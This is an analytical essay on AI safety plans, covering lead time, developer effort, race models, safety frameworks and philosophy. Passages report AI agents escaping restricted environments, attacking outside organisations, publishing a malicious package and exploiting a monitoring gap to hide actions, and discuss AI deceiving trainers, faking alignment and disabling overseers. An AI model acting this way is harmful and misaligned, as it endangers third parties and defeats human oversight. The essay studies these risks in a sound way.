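These effects are very small. Three percent of Lifland's 25 percent is three quarters of a percentage point, and 0.4 percent of Charlotte's 56 percent is less than a quarter of a point. If each doubling of effort raised Lifland's chance of success by 3 percent of its current value, it would take about 23 doublings to get from 25 to 50 percent. Lifland thought much of the variation came from how hard alignment is, which nobody controls.

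If the two are right, assuming twice as many safety researchers hardly changes a reviewer's verdict. That doesn't show that assuming full effort is harmless, because their figures concern only the number of people working on the problem, which is one part of full effort. Lifland had already assumed a fairly cautious Magma in his 25 percent estimate, and said he might be significantly more pessimistic otherwise, so the 3 percent comes on top of a good deal of effort. He also expected work done close to the arrival of transformative AI to matter a lot, and had become slightly more optimistic about its value while writing.

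Some kinds of effort also stop helping if a company just does more of them. Karnofsky suggested punishing an AI especially hard during training for deception that is difficult to detect. Lifland and Charlotte replied that supervisors might think they catch some kind of deception half the time, and so double the penalty, when they catch it only one time in 20. An AI that knew this would still gain by deceiving them. If the supervisors made the penalty far harsher, they would sometimes punish honest behaviour by mistake, and the AI might stop doing anything useful. They would need better judgement to avoid both problems.

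Luck also weakens the link between effort and results. In another of their examples, a careful company has a 10 percent chance of building well-aligned AI and a less careful one has a 4 percent chance. The careful company tests its system and, more often than not, finds that its chance has dropped below 4 percent. It should then prefer to let the less careful company go first. Lifland and Charlotte therefore favoured agreements under which companies would deploy whichever AI was best aligned. Assuming full effort by one company doesn't mean assuming such an agreement, which would need the other companies' consent.

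### Whether time and money become safety

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, predicted that developers would spend 5 to 50 percent of their total investment on alignment, depending on how severe the risk looked. If the risk looked significant but fairly subtle, he expected concern about it to delay development by three to six months. In a typical case where he thought the danger was serious, he expected a delay of one to two years. Longer delays would run into institutional, political and social obstacles.

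Alfour expected investment of 1 to 5 percent, and said it would be hard to distinguish from what a company spent on its reputation after a small accident. But his main objection was that even generous funding would buy little safety. Funders find it very hard to tell which alignment research is good. Researchers work with large, abstract concepts, such as intelligence, that they can't easily break into parts, and they get little measurable feedback on their progress. Christiano pointed out to him that someone could expect companies to spend 30 percent of their resources on alignment and still expect that spending to be ineffective.

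Christiano thought feedback was much easier to get. Researchers can use AI that isn't yet dangerous to study reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, and to measure whether a remedy works. If AI that only pretends to be aligned becomes a problem, he thought it more likely than not that researchers could study that in the laboratory too. If a safety method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can first check whether they understand those of weaker models.

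Alfour doubted that lab results would carry over to deployment. A deployed model might keep notes on the internet, and a tool that looks for dangerous thoughts inside the model would miss any in the notes. More generally, he worried that models would become parts of larger systems that nobody had aligned, and would change what those systems pursue faster than people could follow. Christiano agreed that most of the techniques he had in mind wouldn't help with this. But he expected AI to get faster at solving such problems as well as creating them, and thought the priority was to build AI that was aligned with people and could take over the work.

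They also disagreed about what would make companies slow down. Christiano expected researchers to show an AI behaving well until it was smart enough to disable a weak overseer, with no failed attempts beforehand. He thought this demonstration, together with tests showing that a real AI had some chance of carrying out a coup, would convince the leading companies. Alfour expected people to dismiss the demonstration as a laboratory result that didn't apply to the system they had already deployed. Even Christiano worried that companies might accept the evidence, find the problem hard to fix, and delay only briefly.

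Assuming full effort and a two-year lead settles how much developers will spend and how long they will wait, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about feedback. If Alfour is right, the curve rises slowly even for a company that spends half its budget on alignment, because nobody yet has a way to recognise good research, however competent they are. If Christiano is right, both money and time would help a great deal, and a shortage of either would be a strong reason to expect failure.

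### When the lead determines the effort

So far, the lead and the effort have been separate inputs that the reviewer can set freely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which a developer's lead determines how careful it is.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

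Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than D. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth about s − D to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = D/e, so the leader can be this careful without giving its rival a reason to overtake:

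leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the enmity falls to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the safety level rises to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. A treaty or a merger that made the teams less hostile could therefore reduce the risk as much as a longer lead would.

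Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. The table applies all three formulas to a race where μ is 2, meaning the possible gap in capability is twice the most a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
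|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |

In the model, less enmity always reduces the danger. So does a higher μ, because a team then gains less by skipping precautions. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. The danger is lowest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own, because a leader that learns it is barely ahead gains a reason to cut its precautions.

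In this model, a reviewer who assumes a large enough lead is also assuming full effort, because a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity has no reason to be less than totally safe. The model also has no disasters if every team makes a full effort, whatever the lead.

Granting full effort to the leader alone has a much stranger effect, because it can make disaster more likely when the lead is large. Armstrong and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from the rules of their model. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and suppose the leader insists on total safety with a lead of 0.3. The second team overtakes it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 30 percent, compared with 70 percent in equilibrium. With a lead of 0.8, the second team has to drop its safety below 0.2 to overtake, which it still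 prefers to losing. The chance of disaster is then about 80 percent, compared with only 20 percent in equilibrium.

The model assumes that total safety is always available and takes no time, so a plan can't fail because its method doesn't work or because the research takes too long. A real company needs its lead both to do the safety work and to resist the temptation to skip it. In a discussion of the model at *AI arms race*, one reader objected that teams might need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world, so they wouldn't give up every precaution to win. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator. Real leaders also don't choose their precautions only by calculating what rivals will do. A company far ahead may still be careless, and one with no lead may refuse on principle to build something dangerous.

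A reviewer who grants full effort with a one-month lead is imagining that last company. To judge its plan, the reviewer has to ask what its rivals would do if it slowed down, which depends on how careful they are. A reviewer who instead grants a two-year lead and ordinary effort has to ask why the company would spend those two years on safety, since the lead removes one reason to hurry but the company could still profit from moving fast.

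## How far are real developers and governments from full effort and a secure lead?

No AI company appears to have anything like a two-year lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of any model since GPT-4, for just over three months.

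The gaps between groups of developers are longer. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

These figures mostly fall within the 1 to 12 months that Plan C assumes, and the shorter ones are well below the six months to two years that Karnofsky assumed for Magma. But a lead on a benchmark isn't the same as the lead a safety plan needs.

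The seven-week figure is about how long models, rather than companies, stay at the top, so a company's lead can last longer. If OpenAI releases a model and replaces it seven weeks later with a better one, that counts as a change of leader even though OpenAI was ahead throughout.

The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. In early August 2026, OpenAI had a model called Astra that it thought might be dangerously good at hacking, but the index couldn't include Astra because nobody outside the company could test it. A company deciding whether it has enough of a lead to pause has to guess what models its rivals are keeping private.

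A safety plan depends on a lead over less careful rivals. If two companies would both stop at the same dangerous point and do the same safety work, it hardly matters which gets there first. The lead that matters may therefore be over the third or fourth company, or over anyone who downloads an open model and has enough chips to improve it.

Finally, a pause would change the gap. Epoch's figures show how long rivals took to match a model while the leader kept releasing new ones, which rivals could study and train on. A leader that stopped releasing models might keep its lead longer than the figures suggest. But plans like Plan C call for a pause when AI is doing much of the work of AI research, and by then rivals would have AI help too. Nobody has measured a lead under those conditions, but if that help doubled a rival's speed, the rival would close a four-month gap in about two months.

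The average American lead of seven months over China is the most useful of these figures for a government, because it is roughly how long the United States could hold back all its companies before a Chinese developer caught up. No single American company can count on that lead, because its American rivals would keep going.

### What companies have promised

A company may do more or less than its safety policy promises, so the policy is only indirect evidence of effort, but it is what outsiders can hold the company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

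They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the 12 policies.

| Part of the policy | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides, who checks) | 20 percent | 75 percent |
| Treating risk (safeguards) | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Identifying risk | 16 percent | 47 percent |
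| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17 percent | 39 percent |

The distance from 18 to 54 percent is mostly a shortage of effort, because at least one company has already written each missing practice into a policy. The distance from 54 to 100 percent is harder to interpret, since some of it may reflect effort that no company has made and some may reflect science that does not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap is widest in governance because companies can borrow those practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still be in development.

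The policies are least firm where a plan depends on them most. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure their own risk relative to their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. On loss of control, companies typically describe open research questions instead of the safeguards required by the criteria, so a reviewer has little to assess even when assuming that the company will do everything it has written down.

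Stelling and colleagues scored whether the documents contained commitments, and they warn that practice may differ, so a score of 18 percent doesn't mean that a company is making 18 percent of a full effort. They also allow that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides evidence of how companies behave. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they don't account for the pauses that followed.

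| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The low grades for existential safety reflect more than a lack of effort. The experts doubted some of the main technical approaches, such as reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A company could spend a lot on such an approach and still get a low grade.

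The best-case assumption of full effort supposes that the whole organisation will act on the safety plan, but at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives can apparently still overrule their safety staff. The experts want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, and they couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

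If the table's grades are a fair guide, a lead over xAI or DeepSeek by either of the two companies at the top matters more for safety than a lead by one of those two over the other.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approach a danger threshold. Some now make the promise depend on what competitors do. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead. Such conditions mean that developers without lead time also tend to fall short of full effort, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

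### What companies have actually paused

Stuart Russell, an expert on the panel, said companies had backed away from releasing systems only with suitable safety measures and now planned to release them even if that was demonstrably unsafe. In the months after the experts' evidence ended, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most advanced models.

OpenAI began its pauses after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down a service that its training depended on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and decided case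 by case what could safely restart. For its latest models intended for release, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

A second reason to slow down came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This is useful evidence about effort because a company followed a written rule when doing so was expensive.

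In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. That month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities over the summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay on 30 November. The company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model gets its basic abilities.

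| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Some research, under new controls | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Tests of whether AI agents could break out | 11 days |
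| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pre-training of its next flagship model | Smaller internal research | At least six weeks |

These pauses count as spending the lead, since the companies used the time for safety work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first, while much other work waited. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But OpenAI spent much of its pause repairing its own defences. A plan like Plan C assumes the defences already work, and needs its lead for the harder job of finding out whether an AI can be trusted.

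OpenAI has said little about how much lead it lost to the pauses. It wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position. Neither statement includes a figure. A training run that stopped for both pauses lost 25 days. The company as a whole presumably lost less, because other work continued, though its largest run waited longer than two weeks.

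Some precautions continue to slow a developer after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. A less careful rival could use that computing power for research, so a precaution like this keeps reducing the developer's lead a little for as long as it stays in place.

Anthropic's six-week delay was about a fifth of the average American lead over China. It was also nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index, so it may have used up any lead Anthropic had over its closest American rival. Anthropic expected its smaller research projects to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it.

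Anthropic's November delay is the strongest evidence of effort so far. OpenAI paused in the summer and in September after its agents had escaped or attacked somebody, and even a fairly careless company might stop then. Amodei said that no incident caused Anthropic's delay, and that the company had decided to require a higher standard of safety for its next generation of models than it could meet at the time. It did so within two weeks of listing on the stock market and raising $81.3 billion, and new shareholders don't usually welcome a delayed product. A sceptic could answer that with that much money, Anthropic could easily afford a six-week delay.

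January will be a better test, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by then. If Anthropic extends a costly delay because it hasn't met its own standard, it will be acting as the best-case assumption supposes. If it starts on time, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it met the standard or lowered it.

In 2026 Anthropic paused even though it had dropped its promise to do so. OpenAI also has a general commitment to respond appropriately, "including by slowing or stopping", whenever proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk, and it says it acted on that commitment in the summer. At both companies, the leaders decide what risk is acceptable. A reviewer can credit them for what they did this year without assuming that they would do it again with a rival two weeks behind.

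### Calls for a slower pace

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had argued for slowing down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

In his November essay, Amodei went further and set out principles for a federal law. As UA.News describes them, companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, and government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models. A regulator could ban the release of any model that was too dangerous. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that most companies complied. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety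 techniques improved.

An essay is weak evidence of a developer's effort. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behavior or what they supported in legislatures. Using outside evaluators is a more substantial commitment, because they would make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a bad result.

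A law could also affect lead time, which none of the voluntary measures does. At present, a company that slows down uses up its own lead. If every American company had to meet the same standard before a training run, Anthropic could delay without OpenAI overtaking it, and the lead that mattered would be the one over China. OpenAI's proposal could have the same effect if it bound everyone.

Meta's stated position had also shifted by November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people shouldn't accept a handover of society to AI and that researchers would have to depart from the default path. A reviewer can infer very little from this about Meta's effort or lead time until the company changes what it builds or how fast it builds it.

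### Failures of careful operation

Full effort requires competence as well as willingness to pause. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. According to Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the incidents dated back to April and involved two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

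In this case, Anthropic, the company with the highest safety grade, made mistakes in setting up tests of how dangerous its models were. Nearly every safety plan asks for such tests, and there is no sign that Anthropic was cutting corners to ship a product.

OpenAI made mistakes of its own. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. The company later acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every case in which its models used tools. It spent August strengthening its systems, but in September a model got out through a configuration error.

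During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and misconfigured services that OpenAI ran, and used these to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said it hadn't found a route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research had found a weakness in the monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and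 Redwood had not verified this.

The best-case assumption requires developers to be candid about bad results, and OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic's breaches are public because Anthropic disclosed them. Both companies were more candid than their critics might have expected, though they only came closer to what the assumption requires.

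The incidents count against plans that assume careful operation. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* relies on repeated testing, and each test is another opportunity for a mistake. To use invented numbers, suppose a plan needs 200 tests of a dangerous model and the company sets up one test in 100 wrongly. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 87 percent. Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, it is about 18 percent. A company that responded to danger by testing more, without also becoming more careful, would make more of these mistakes.

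In 2026, the two companies with the highest safety grades each made ordinary human errors more than once. People have so far been able to clean up after such errors, but they might not be able to if the model in a badly configured test could take over. A safety plan for models that capable needs enough layers of protection to withstand an ordinary human error.

More lead time would help somewhat, since hurried people make more mistakes. OpenAI found and fixed flaws in 11 days. But Anthropic's incidents went back to April and became public only at the end of July. A company that took that long to notice a mistake during a four-month pause would have little time left to correct it.

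### What governments have agreed

Governments could supply the effort and time that companies lack, and in September 2026 the American government took a step towards each. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. They are to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

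The accord concerns how much effort companies put into safety. It addresses internal audit, the part of company policy with the most room for improvement. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for it. The accord's measures don't slow anyone's research, so they don't give anyone more time.

The government has also asked companies to hold models back. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess the model's abilities. In an earlier directive, the government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. These cases show that American officials can get a leading company to wait. But a company can keep training its next model while it waits to release the current one,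 so such delays use up very little of its lead.

The law is mild where it applies. According to Stelling and colleagues, a California act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. The sum is trivial for a company that can raise $81.3 billion. The act also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can't violate a commitment it has removed. Four of the leading companies had weakened their pause pledges by the summer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the safety index that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had anything durable to replace it.

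After Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments said its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

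The channel could be useful in an emergency. If an American company's agents attacked computers in China, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, officials could use it to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But the September statements commit neither government to the joint chip controls and inspections that Plan A needs. The agreement affects lead time only indirectly, by making a later deal to slow down a little easier to negotiate.

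Trump and Xi met again in November, in China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, though VOA notes that no written statement included this. Such an agreement may well prevent a terrible accident, but it covers how armies use AI and doesn't affect how carefully companies build it or how long they can wait.

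Plan A also needs an American president who wants to regulate AI jointly with China. During the same visit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that people had to watch it and be careful. Some politicians want much stricter regulation, including Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat who has called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

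The American government affects lead time mainly through chips. It restricts China's access to the most advanced ones, which probably lengthens America's lead. It also allows some sales under licence, such as those of Nvidia's H200, which probably shorten the lead. The government wants to stay ahead of China, but it has no policy of using the lead for safety work. If the restrictions gained America another three months, its companies could use all of that time to compete with one another.

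## Should a plan be faulted because people will not carry it out?

A plan might rely on the American government to use its lead for safety work, which the government has shown no intention of doing. It isn't obvious whether this is a fault in the plan or only in the government. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much people's future failings should affect what they ought to do now, and their usual example is an academic who procrastinates.

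### Professor Procrastinate

Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and never finish, and nobody would review the book, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor can find somebody less suitable. Only his own habits would stop him from writing the review. Should he accept?

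*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made the case famous, and *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019) retells it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith had published an earlier version in 1978, about comments on a student's job talk.

Actualists think he ought to decline, because they judge accepting by what would actually happen if he did. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Both sides agree about what he can do and what he will do, but they disagree about which of these determines his duty.

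The main objection to possibilism is that people who act on their supposed duty can bring about the worst possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Christopher Woodard's example of Smith, a woman who is nervous about flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board, but if she bought the ticket she wouldn't board. A possibilist who treats prudence like morality has to conclude that she ought to buy a ticket she will waste.

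The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but an actualist still has to conclude that he ought to kill one person today, because his bad character would otherwise lead him to kill ten.

A reviewer of AI safety plans who thinks like a possibilist may wrongly recommend a plan that the company will abandon at the most dangerous point, while one who thinks like an actualist may wrongly excuse a company from pausing because it wouldn't pause anyway.

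Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think the professor's case has two correct answers. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as writing that the choice of options depends on "exactly which question you want the answer to". He ought to decline if the question is whether to accept, but he ought to accept and write the review if the question is what he ought to do over the whole period. He can't follow both answers, but they reply that if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, so he would no longer have a duty to decline.

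This reply works only if there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) considers a professor who is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to fail. Even if he accepts and does write the review, he had a strong reason to decline, because failure was likely when he accepted. Forecasts about companies and governments are always uncertain in this way. According to Friedman, Plan A's authors individually gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo has since raised his own estimate from 15 to 18 percent.

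A friend who knew the professor well would advise him to decline, which seems to count against possibilism. The philosopher Fred Feldman answers that the best advice is sometimes false. Suppose hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what we tell him. We shouldn't tell him to turn right. So a possibilist can consistently hold that the professor ought to accept and that his friend ought to advise him to decline.

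A reviewer whose advice a company may act on is in the friend's position. The reviewer can think that the company ought to adopt a plan and follow it to the end, and still advise against starting because the company will do only half of it. The plan is then bad advice for that company, even though it is correct about what the company ought to do.

Some philosophers look for a position in between. In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen (2016) keep both answers by supposing there are two moral "oughts". Others ask what a person can make sure of now. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a course of action securable if the person can form an intention now that would lead them to carry it out. The professor can't secure the review if he won't write it no matter what he decides today.

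Securability is a useful idea for AI plans because a company can often do more than resolve to act later. Sincerely intending to pause in two years may not guarantee a pause, since the company may have new managers, new investors and a closer rival by then. But it can give an outside body the power to stop a training run, or support a law that would compel it to pause. The professor could similarly pay the editor a deposit that he would lose if he missed the deadline. If a plan depends on a later sacrifice, the important question is whether anybody can do something now that makes that sacrifice likely.

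### Won't and can't

In his 1971 theory of justice, the political philosopher John Rawls assumed strict compliance, meaning that everyone acts justly and does their part to uphold just institutions. He left problems such as punishment and civil disobedience to a separate theory of partial compliance. He accepted that these problems were more urgent, but thought people needed the ideal theory first to understand them properly.

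The best-case assumption is narrower than Rawls's assumption of strict compliance, under which everybody complies. If every AI developer complied with a good safety plan, there would be no careless rivals and much less need for a lead. A reviewer who makes the best-case assumption supposes only that one developer tries fully while its rivals behave as they do now.

David Estlund, another political philosopher, argues that a theory of justice can be correct even if no society will ever live up to it, because being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to. A man who never does his share of the housework still ought to do it, even if his family can confidently predict that he won't. But Estlund doesn't conclude that people should act as if everyone will meet the standard. Even if a society ought to build certain institutions and comply with them, it doesn't follow that the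 society ought to build them if nobody will comply.

Estlund's defence works for objections about willingness but not about ability, and some of the political objections to Plan A are about ability. Friedman argues that a state's capacity is specific to particular tasks, so fear alone won't make a government capable of new ones. China is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies, but much less suited to independent auditing or truthful disclosure of work with military links. America has stronger legal institutions and private expertise, but is much less able to direct companies quickly. In Friedman's view, Plan A in effect assumes that each country has the strengths of both.

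If he is right, even a president trying as hard as possible couldn't create the necessary institutions in about three years. The difference between "won't" and "can't" is also less clear for a government than for one man deciding whether to do his housework. Each Chinese official might be able to disclose honestly, but no single person can decide that the whole state will.

Friedman's objection about bargaining is harder to classify. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, and he thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Both governments could sign either deal, so Estlund could say they are at fault if they refuse. But anyone choosing which agreement to draft still needs to know that they will refuse.

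### When half a plan is worse than none

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result known as the theory of the second best. If the best possible outcome requires several conditions and one of them can't be met, meeting all the others is not generally the best remaining option.

A standard example is a polluting factory with no competitors. In an ideal economy, the factory would not pollute and would face competition. If nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make things worse, because competing factories would produce more and pollute more.

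An AI developer can be in the same situation. Suppose it plans to race until it is a year ahead and then spend that year on safety work. Racing adds risk, because it brings dangerous AI sooner and gives rivals a reason to hurry. To use invented numbers, suppose the world avoids catastrophe 70 percent of the time if the developer follows the whole plan, but only 25 percent of the time if it gains the lead and then keeps racing. A more modest plan, in which it keeps pace with its rivals and takes easy precautions, avoids catastrophe 40 percent of the time.

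If q is the chance that the developer spends its lead once it has one, then

chance of success from racing = 0.25 + 0.45q

Racing is more likely to succeed than the humbler plan, which has a 40 percent chance, only if q is more than one third. If q is 20 percent, racing has a 34 percent chance of success and the humbler plan is better. If q is 60 percent, racing has a 52 percent chance and is the better plan. The developer faces the same kind of choice as the professor, since racing is like accepting the invitation and spending the lead is like writing the review.

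Outsiders will find q hard to estimate. Karnofsky, whose wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, thinks a careful company with a lead could do a great deal of good. But he also points out that, until AI could threaten humanity's existence, a company can nearly always argue that it has to move fast and raise money now to do good later. So a company that means to spend its lead and one that doesn't can behave the same way for years. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that q isn't zero, but they were short.

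Lipsey and Lancaster's result shows that a reviewer has to check which steps of a plan depend on which others. It doesn't show that half a plan is usually worse than none. In Plan A, publishing AI research helps outsiders find errors, and the controls on chips limit what a careless project can do with that research. If governments arranged the publication but never controlled the chips, careless projects would get the best methods without having to develop them. Controlling the chips without publishing the research would lose some of the plan's benefits but wouldn't create this danger.

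Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, says in remarks quoted by Zvi that the plan is reasonably robust to "partial or lower-quality implementation", that similar proposals still seem good, and that badly done versions can develop into better ones. He thinks the plan's core, verification and very strong transparency, is enough to go pretty far.

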